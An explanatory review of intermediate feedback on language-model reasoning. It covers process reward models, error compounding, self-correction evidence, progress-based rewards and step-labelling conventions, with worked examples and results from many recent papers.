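# Feedback on a Language Model's Reasoning Before the Answer Is Finished

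## What intermediate feedback is and why it is wanted

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Each sentence is therefore part of the input to every later one. These models tend to answer hard questions better when they write out their working first. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the model that writes it is called the generator.

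A trace divides into steps, each of which may be a line of algebra, a paragraph or, for an agent (a language model that acts through software tools), a single tool call. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps so far. Intermediate feedback is a verdict on a prefix, or on its latest step, given before the generator reaches an answer. A verifier is whatever gives the verdict. Some verifiers are trained scorers, such as process reward models, which score each step, and outcome reward models, which give one score to the finished response. Others are language models acting as judges, or ordinary programs such as proof checkers.

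Much of language models' current skill at long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the best-known published methods, the score depends mainly on the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but did not directly score the content of the reasoning trace.

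### Three times to correct a model

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), provides the field's standard classification, which sorts methods by when the correction happens. Training-time correction changes the model's parameters before anyone uses it. The survey treats this as the ideal, but outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, and the feedback may not exist yet at training time. The preprint by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) adds that the feedback must take a form that training can optimise, such as a number. Generation-time correction steers the text while the model is writing it. Post-hoc correction criticises and revises the text after the model has finished. It does not change the parameters, and the feedback can be in prose.

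Pan and colleagues group two different strategies under generation-time correction. Generate-then-rank, now usually called best-of-N, samples many complete solutions and keeps the one that a critic scores highest. The critic evaluates only finished solutions, so its feedback is coarse, long outputs are hard for it to assess, and correction cannot begin until the whole output exists. Feedback-guided decoding, which is intermediate feedback in the strict sense, scores each step as it appears and lets a search procedure drop bad partial solutions. Beam search, for example, extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each step.

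Intermediate feedback works only as well as the critic can judge partial output, and Pan and colleagues name this as the central difficulty. Their example is summarization, where quality depends on the whole text. Omitting the main finding from the first paragraph is a fault only if the second paragraph omits it too. Translating questions into database queries is at the other extreme, because a program can run part of a query and use the result to guide the rest. Mathematics is in between, because a reader can often check a line of algebra immediately but can't yet tell whether the approach will work.

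### Errors that carry forward

Suppose a generator gets each step right 98% of the time and a problem takes 50 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free trace is 0.98^50, or about 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule as p^t, for t steps of accuracy p, and derives from it that a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 98% accuracy, the model has even odds of completing 34 steps without error, and at 99% accuracy, 69 steps. The paper emphasises the optimistic reading of this formula, which is that halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete.

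The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the two bias its result in opposite directions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. Each turn gives the model a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier outputs with wrong ones at a chosen rate. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, and using a larger model did not remove the effect.

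By contrast, thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began more or less afresh. The result therefore does not show what happens to an error inside a single long trace.

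Evidence suggests that models have trouble recovering from a bad start. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) describes an experiment in which models continued from the first 15% of the tokens in wrong attempts. Accuracy fell by up to 27.5% on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, and rose by up to 20.2% when the opening came from a correct attempt instead. Adding "wait" or "however" after the bad opening, to prompt the models to reconsider, did not enable them to recover. In a similar test, *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a gap of nearly 20 points for a 14-billion-parameter model starting from bad openings. Letting the model see reasoning from parallel attempts narrowed the gap to about 8 points.

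*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 484 failed attempts by four reasoning models on hard competition problems. In 89% of them, an early wrong commitment survived all later reflection. Across the attempts, 44.4% of such commitments came in the first fifth of the reasoning. The 89% does not measure how often models repair their errors, because attempts in which reflection worked would usually have ended correctly and been left out of the sample. A second experiment is more informative because it compares restarts with and without the error. When GPT-OSS-20B restarted just before the wrong commitment, it reached a correct answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% when it restarted from a later moment of self-checking with the error still in the text.

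Errors accumulate less when a generator corrects some of them itself, so the value of outside feedback depends heavily on how much it can correct. If the generator in the 50-step example fixed half of its errors before they did any damage, its effective error rate would be 1% and its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error would rise from 36% to about 61%. If it fixed nine in ten, the chance would be about 90%.

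### What generators repair on their own

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Several positive results had used the true answer to decide when to revise, or had started from needlessly weak first responses. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as from a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large datasets, often of more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, and that models could use such feedback when they had it.

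Reasoning models correct themselves more often than ordinary models, which fits the survey's exception for large-scale training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model at 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the ordinary models'. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained at least one detected failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for reasoning models.

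Some of this repair never shows in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in reasoning traces for grade-school word problems. In 55–78% of cases, models of the R1 family left the error uncorrected in the trace but still gave the correct final answer. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made open corrections much more often, backtracking and recovering in 42.7% of the grade-school cases and 81.9% of the harder MATH-500 ones. A verifier that reads only the text would see a fatal error in many attempts that were going to reach the correct answer.

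Models are still weak at correcting errors that leave no visible sign. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Qwen3-14B left a wrong path and reached a correct answer in 622 traces, compared with 25 for its base version. But 78% of those 622 corrections came after an explicit contradiction, a failed check or an invalid derivation had surfaced. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what each step established as the smaller Qwen3-8B worked through logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. The model's own checks seldom caught a step that its earlier results did not support, and the final answer then relied on that step.

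Locating an error in its reasoning is apparently easier for a model than detecting that there is one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, picks out the faulty one and resamples from the last correct point. When a perfect verifier identified which answers were wrong, the procedure achieved a self-correction gain of 15–31%, which is an upper limit because real verifiers make mistakes.

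### Wasted computation and irreversible actions

A generator that has gone wrong rarely stops early. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 97% of the models it tested used significantly more computation on incorrect traces than on correct ones, often looping or drifting until they had filled the context window. Hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so a good stopping rule would not save all of the extra computation. But single attempts still waste a lot of it. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B dropped a hypothesis that could still have led to a solution, it typically used about a fifth of the attempt's tokens elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all.

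Early feedback could in principle cut such attempts short, but it is hard to know which ones to cut. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on recent frontier models and separated plain waste, such as reading an unchanged file twice, from detours, which look reasonable when the agent takes them and turn out to be unnecessary only afterwards. Removing plain waste from running agents eliminated 41–46% of their reasoning and largely preserved performance on two benchmarks. Cutting at the wrong moment still hurt performance. On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, deleting the text marked as waste after the very first turn lowered the share of solved tasks from 75.3% to 65.6%. Detours are even harder to handle, because they are identified in hindsight and a verifier sees only the reasoning so far.

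Agents also take steps that later reasoning cannot undo, such as making a payment or sending a message to a customer. Sinha and colleagues note that self-correction is promising for tasks in which mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. For other tasks, feedback has to arrive before the action runs, while a program or a person can still block it.

### One score for a whole attempt

Training is another reason to want verdicts on steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when a long response earns a single reward at the end, it is difficult to know which tokens were responsible, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, avoids this problem. *OPPO* (2026) explains that GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, standardises each attempt's reward against the group, and assigns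 the result to every token in that attempt.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and earns a reward of 1 for each of two right answers and 0 for each of six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token in a right attempt a credit of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong one about −0.58. If a wrong attempt has forty sound steps and an error in the forty-first, training penalizes all forty-one equally. Much of this averages out over many attempts, because sound steps appear more often in successful ones, but the training signal is still noisy, and more so for longer traces. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods that instead distribute the final reward over individual tokens or steps.

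The opposite mistake is to reward a false step because the attempt reached a correct answer. How often that can happen depends on how many correct answers rest on bad reasoning. Several studies from 2026 measured this and got very different results.

Puduppully and colleagues made the cleanest measurement, using iGSM, a generator of synthetic word problems. In one problem, the solver is given the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each organ in each manatee, and must work out how many organs a marsh has. The generator also records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check whether each step of a trace uses only names defined earlier, takes the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and then tested them on longer problems.

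| Operations in the problem | Correct answers, of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. Their only fault was that they didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Two features of the design raise the number of correct answers with invalid traces. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible answers and makes lucky correct answers common (always answering zero scores about 15%). The checker also rejects a step that reads the wrong quantity even when its value happens to equal the right one. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to frontier systems. The more useful result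 is that a correct answer became weaker evidence of valid reasoning as problems moved beyond the training range.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers, depending on the model, a much higher figure. The study examined 10,734 traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three language models judged each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. In Advani's example, a model computes 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then reaches the correct answer by writing the product as 12 instead of 16.

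The averaging makes these percentages hard to interpret. A four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and is judged "flawed", while a ten-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if every later step depends on the wrong one. The judges agreed with one another substantially but not closely, and the models are old and small. Prompting the models to criticise their own reasoning usually made it worse, much as Kamoi and colleagues would have predicted.

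*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. In some of these traces, the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the text. In others, it later corrected its reasoning but left the earlier error in the trace.

The best evidence so far on frontier models is reassuring about their answers but less so about their reasoning traces. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which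 side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

Most of those errors did no harm. Eight occurred in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, on a question about a mute on a violin bridge, the model correctly said that a resonance frequency goes down but justified this by a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The sample is small, and even careful readers found it hard to locate errors. Where the human and AI reviews both identified a first error, they chose the same step only 51% of the time. Still, a verifier that halted every attempt at its first false step would have discarded all 24 of these correct answers, which is a good reason to judge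 whether a step is true separately from whether the attempt is likely to succeed.

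## What a verdict on unfinished reasoning can mean

Someone reading half a solution can ask whether the latest line is true, how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from there, or whether the latest line helped. Researchers have trained verifiers to answer each of these questions and have called most of these verifiers process reward models, although the three answers often differ.

### Step correctness, success probability and progress

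Let x be the problem and s_1, s_2, … the steps of the trace. Step correctness, c_t, is 1 if step s_t is true and follows from x and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. A verifier can only estimate it. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, write V_t for the probability that step t is correct given that every earlier step is. Multiplying these values gives the chance that the trace so far is free of errors:

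Pr(no error in steps 1 to t) = V_1 × V_2 × … × V_t

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored whole solutions with this product in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their PRM800K dataset of about 800,000 human step labels is still widely used to train verifiers.

Success probability concerns the future of the trace:

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s_1, …, s_t, generator)

The generator appears in the formula because it has to complete the solution. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the same quantity as the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that end in the correct answer. There are too many possible continuations to list, so researchers usually estimate q from a sample of rollouts.

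The value of q depends on which model generates the completions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, complete the prefixes of the same 1,000 solutions, and labelled each step by whether the completions succeeded. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer. The correctness of a step such as 6 × 16 = 96 does not depend on which model continues the solution.

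Progress is the change in success probability that a step brings about, which reinforcement learning calls the step's advantage:

progress_t = q_t − q_(t−1)

Finding the remainder when 3^100 is divided by 7 shows how far the three can diverge. The short solution starts from 3^6 = 729, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainders repeat every six powers. Since 100 = 6 × 16 + 4, the answer is the remainder of 3^4 = 81, which is 4. Suppose a generator without a calculator solves this in 60% of attempts. The values of q below are invented for illustration. The third row continues from the second, and the other rows start from the problem alone.

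| Next step | Correct? | q before | q after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the task: find r between 0 and 6 such that 3^100 − r is a multiple of 7 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Notes that remainders repeat every six powers, and writes 100 = 6 × 16 + 2 | No | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Rechecks: 6 × 16 is 96, so the leftover is 4 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Writes out 3^100 in full, all 48 digits, in order to divide it by 7 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

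The restatement is true but doesn't help solve the problem. The step with the faulty division does help, because it also contains the idea that solves the problem, and this generator usually rechecks its arithmetic. The 48-digit number is correct, but the generator will almost certainly make a mistake in the long division that follows. If it had a calculator, q at that point would be close to 1. A verifier that judged only whether each step was correct would stop the attempt with the faulty division, which is the most promising, and approve the least promising one.

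Restatements also cause trouble in practice. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that step verifiers can give high scores to text that repeats the problem or lists its constraints without finding a strategy, so they combine step correctness with success probability when steering a generator. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label a step "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable, and "positive" if it also moved towards the solution. Early in the project, annotators built solutions one step at a time, and many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

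Yet the distinction hardly mattered when Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to pick among finished solutions. The scorer picked a correct solution on 78.2% of problems when neutral steps counted as good, and on 77.4% when they counted as bad. Progress probably matters more when a search has to choose the next step, because a finished solution has already got past any useless steps.

Training a scorer on one of these quantities does not make it good at another. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), scorers trained on success rates were much worse at locating errors than a scorer trained on human step labels, even though they had more training data.

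### Measuring progress with a second model

By 2024, automatically labelled process rewards had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% when used as training rewards. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) attributed the small gain to the choice of target. Earlier scorers estimated q, which mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In their example, a beam search has room for two prefixes. One candidate step lowers its prefix's probability of success by 0.05, while another raises a different prefix's probability by 0.20. A search that ranks by q can keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one because the harmful step started from a better position.

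The obvious way to measure progress is to use the generator's own q, but in reinforcement learning this adds nothing. Standard training already compares how well a step turns out with the average from the same position, so a bonus for the generator's own progress pushes it in the same direction as the final-answer reward. On hard problems the signal also disappears, because the generator nearly always fails and its q stays near 0 whatever it writes. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each prefix. With π for the generator, μ for the prover and α for the weight on progress, a step scores

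q^π_t + α × (q^μ_t − q^μ_(t−1))

A very strong prover is not useful. If it can solve the problem from any point, it succeeds as often after a useless restatement as before it, so nearly every step shows a progress of about 0. Rewarding the strong prover's success probability itself is worse, because a restatement then gets full reward. Generators trained that way learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover is equally uninformative because it fails from every point.

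Best-of-K sampling is a simple way to build something in between. If the generator succeeds from a prefix with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the generator's success probability is 0.05 after one candidate step and 0.15 after another, a gap of 0.10. With K = 4, the probabilities become 0.19 and 0.48, and the gap widens to 0.29. With K = 128, both exceed 0.99 and the gap is almost zero.

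Setlur and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the guaranteed improvement from a training update grows with the variation in the prover's progress across the generator's candidate steps. It shrinks when the prover and the generator disagree strongly about which steps are good. The theorem does not require the prover to be the better problem-solver, so a weaker model can help a stronger one. In a toy task where the generator had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers, progress rewards helped only when the prover was neither too weak nor too strong.

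The main experiments used Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the MATH competition problems, and trained verifiers to predict progress. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It also needed less computation for the same accuracy, by a factor of 1.5–5 in the paper's summary and 5–10 in its detailed results. But this comparison changes the search method as well as the score, since beam search steers the generator and best-of-N only selects among finished answers. Comparing it with beam search on q alone is a fairer test, and there adding progress made the search about eight times as efficient. For the smallest generator, best-of-4 provers did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 provers. The 27-billion-parameter generator gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from a prover of its own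 size.

In reinforcement learning, progress rewards made the two smaller models over 7% more accurate than outcome rewards alone, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both, although both generators soon overtook it. The trained models also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This fits the proposed explanation that progress rewards reinforce good steps inside failed attempts. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a prover automatically as the generator improves.

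A later comparison by Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, found a smaller benefit. They trained scorers based on Qwen3 with each kind of label and used them to select solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.2% with the combined progress score and 45.4% with q. They also propose a faster measure of progress that needs no rollouts and cut labelling time by 84%. The measure is the rise in the correct answer's log-probability when the step is added to the model's input, minus the average rise for several plausible wrong answers.

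*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure but credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. Steps that merely regain lost confidence therefore get no credit. Both measures require the correct answer, so they can be used to label training data but not to directly judge reasoning on a new problem.

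Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should not mainly measure correctness, because a generator may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find the answer. That is reasonable when only the final answer matters. But Lightman and colleagues wanted step feedback partly because it rewards a model for following reasoning that humans endorse, and for that purpose a false step is a fault even if it helps the model find the answer.

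### Evidence that is not yet on the page

Success probability and progress are forecasts, so they are uncertain early in a trace. Lee and colleagues found that their measure was noisy over the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer, and they got better results by using rollouts for the first step.

The definitions annotators use to judge whether a step is correct often refer to what comes later. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for locating the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. A verifier given only the text so far cannot determine whether the justification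 will come in the next line. Some program-based checkers can return "not yet known" in such cases, but most trained scorers have to output a number.

Annotators also have information that the verifier lacks. In the 2022 study they saw a reference solution, and in the study by Lightman and colleagues they saw the correct final answer. A verifier trained on these labels sees only the prefix, but it has to imitate the judgments of people who knew the answer.

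Small differences in how an error is defined can change the verdict. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier trained on labels from the proof checker Lean. These labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. On *ProcessBench*, this verifier often flagged a step before the benchmark's first error. Three successive versions from the same training run did so in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The developers attribute most of the verifier's gap on the benchmark to the difference in labelling conventions, but they did not test this.

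### Where a step begins and ends

Judging a step also requires a way to divide the trace into steps, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreement in the literature on what a step is. Most researchers cut at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, because cutting at every blank line can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. *Stepwise Penalization* cuts after a roughly fixed number of tokens, regardless of meaning.

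The generator can also mark its own steps. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that blank lines often separate an explanation from the equation it explains. It therefore trains the model to write in chunks that each contain a complete logical move, which also leaves fewer steps to label. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, impose a stricter format for questions about images. Each step has a name, a thought and a reflection that ties it to the image and to earlier steps. This makes the boundaries clear but requires retraining the generator.

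Where a solution is divided into steps can change the verdict. In the remainder problem, the faulty step contains a true observation about repeating remainders and an incorrect division. Judged as one step, it is incorrect but makes progress. If it is split in two, the first step is correct and makes a large gain, and the second is incorrect and causes a small loss. The number of steps also affects any score calculated by multiplying the step scores together. If every step scores 0.99, a 10-step solution scores 0.90 and a 40-step solution scores 0.67. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind against longer solutions.

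### After the first error

Suppose the generator never corrects its mistake and next writes that 3^2 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The arithmetic is right and follows from the previous line, but it leads to the wrong answer. *ProcessBench* calls the correctness of such steps "ambiguous or debatable" and therefore asks only for the first error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first error. This kept the work affordable and simplified the comparison with outcome labels, since both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and step labels add only its location. The 2022 word-problem study instead labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect.

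This "once wrong, always wrong" rule made sense for models that seldom corrected themselves, but it suits reasoning models badly because they often backtrack and recover. Yang and colleagues tested three open scorers on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solver made an error and then fixed it. The best scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B.

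Yang and colleagues propose two rules for the steps that follow an error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. They had a language model label 1.7 million samples under these rules and trained a scorer on the result. In best-of-64 selection on MATH-500, it reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best existing scorer, but when the scorers chose each next step during generation, it led by only 75.0% to 74.0%. These comparisons do not show how much the rules contributed, because no baseline used the same labelling model and data with the old convention.

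Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the scorer. At each point the trace is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Step t breaks a valid trace with probability α_t and repairs a broken one with probability β_t. (This α is unrelated to the weight used by Setlur and colleagues.) The probability g_t that the trace is valid after step t is then

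g_t = g_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_(t−1)) × β_t

If β is always 0, repair is impossible, which is the "once wrong, always wrong" case. The formula then reduces to a product of the values 1 − α_t, the same kind of score that Lightman and colleagues used. For example, if validity g is 0.95 before the faulty division, and the scorer gives that step a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repair, validity falls to about 0.10. If the recheck then has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.02, validity rises to 0.82. Without the repair term, it would stay below 0.10.

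The method improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Its evidence for repairs is weak because the step labels come from PRM800K, which stops at the first error. The scorer therefore has to learn what a repair looks like mainly from whether whole solutions end correctly. Gan and colleagues used filtered outcome data to reduce the number of solutions that reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

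Trial hypotheses are also hard to judge, because a step such as "suppose n = 1" makes no claim that could be false. In one *LeanPRM* example, a solver looking for a number larger than an arbitrary N first tries n = 1. In a later step, it states that this cannot work but tries to prove the bound anyway. Lean rejects the attempt, and the labels mark that step and the next as incorrect. Those labels are right for a finished proof, but a search normally involves trying candidates and discarding the ones that fail.

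In a 2026 study of reasoning traces, Nyandwi and colleagues measured how much accuracy differs between traces with and without a given behaviour. Across text-only models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less accurate, those that tested hypotheses were about as accurate (+1.0), and those with self-correction were 12.4 points more accurate. Because models express more doubt on hard problems, the researchers also compared repeated attempts by Qwen3-4B at the same 250 MATH-500 problems. In the thinking version of the model, acknowledging uncertainty was no longer associated with lower accuracy, and attempts with self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate than attempts without it. A verifier that lowers a trace's score for changing course would therefore often penalise the better attempts.

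In the text-only models, confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the behaviours most strongly associated with correct answers. Accuracy was 99.6% when it was present and 20.0% when it was absent. But the language model that labelled the traces could see the correct answer, which may have influenced what it counted as justified confidence. A verifier judging a prefix can't see the answer, so these figures are little evidence of how well it could use the same signal.

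Labels for reasoning models should therefore allow for recovery from an early mistake without assuming it. In the failed attempts that Chen, Yu and colleagues examined, the models kept most of their early wrong commitments through all later reflection.

### Text that is judged as a whole

A summary or a reply to a user has no final answer to check, and people usually judge it when it is complete. Reward models for such text learn from pairs of responses where a person preferred one. The usual training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Several methods then use the same model to score unfinished text, adding a multiple of r to the log-probability of each candidate next token.

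Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this loss does not constrain the scores of prefixes. For instance, a reward model could give 0 to every prefix and the full score only at the last token. It would rank finished texts perfectly but provide no guidance until the text was almost complete.

The theorem describes the worst case that training permits, and real reward models do better. In Rashid and colleagues' summarization test, guidance from a reward model trained on full texts raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. Training on prefixes as well raised it to 2.36. The English–German translation test used BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Guidance from the model trained on full texts lowered the score from 31.7 to 29.4, while the one trained on prefixes raised it to 33.2. The margins of error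 were about 3.5 points, so the translation result is only suggestive.

Rashid and colleagues gave each prefix the label of the full text it came from. Many individual labels are then meaningless, since a rejected summary can begin just as well as a preferred one. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefix scores reflects the probability that a text with one opening will beat a text with the other, so the prefix score becomes a forecast, much like q. Using prefix scores did not always work as well as waiting for the whole text. On dialogue, choosing the best of ten finished replies earned a much higher reward (0.17 compared with −0.88), though it took more computation.

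*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion instead. This suits a search that can find that completion, but it would be a poor target for mathematics, because even a prefix with a mistake can almost always be completed perfectly by noting the mistake and starting again.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had already trained a predictor on prefixes for simpler properties, such as whether a text is formal. Their method chooses each token according to

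P(token | prefix, property) ∝ P(property | prefix + token) × P(token | prefix)

The last factor comes from the unmodified generator. The factor before it comes from a small classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have the property. This factor corresponds to q, with "has the property" in place of "has the correct answer". Yang and Klein trained the classifier on every prefix of each example, paired with the label of the full example.

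Some properties can be enforced without predicting the rest of the text. Yang and Klein call a rule "prefix-checkable" if a program can enforce it by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. Topic and formality are not prefix-checkable, and even rhyme benefits from planning ahead. When their system was asked to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear", it could have written "clear" right after the seventh syllable. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

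On 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, 44% of the completions met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the unmodified GPT-2. In a test of writing on a given topic, human raters judged 74% of the texts to be on topic, compared with 45% for a method that optimised only the next token. The gains were smaller in translation, where the system had to make informal speech more formal without changing its meaning. With a translator fine-tuned on similar conversations, the method raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. Yang and Klein note that the method cannot guarantee the desired property, because the classifier's forecast is approximate.

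## Scorers trained on step labels, from people or from a model

Most verifiers for mathematical reasoning are language models retrained to score steps instead of writing them. They are trained on solutions in which the first error is marked. At first, developers paid people to read thousands of solutions and mark the errors. Newer methods derive the marks from final answers, from proof checkers or, in one case from 2026, from a language model's own predictions.

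### From a marker to a score

Developers build such a scorer by inserting a marker after every step and running the model over the text. At each marker, the model computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that encodes what it has read so far. In an ordinary language model, a final layer turns this list into probabilities for the next token. The scorers in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* replace that layer with a small two-layer network that outputs a score for the step. Lightman and colleagues' scorer still predicted tokens, but it learned to predict a label for each step as the token after it.

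These models read from left to right, so the score at a marker depends only on the prefix. One pass over a finished solution therefore gives the same scores as grading each prefix while the generator is still writing. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adds a pass that reads the steps in reverse, so the scores of earlier steps also depend on later ones and this equivalence no longer holds.

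Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the usual training loss in terms of the position of the first error. Let r_t be the scorer's probability that step t is correct. If the label puts the first error at step j, the loss is

−[log r_1 + … + log r_(j−1) + log(1 − r_j)]

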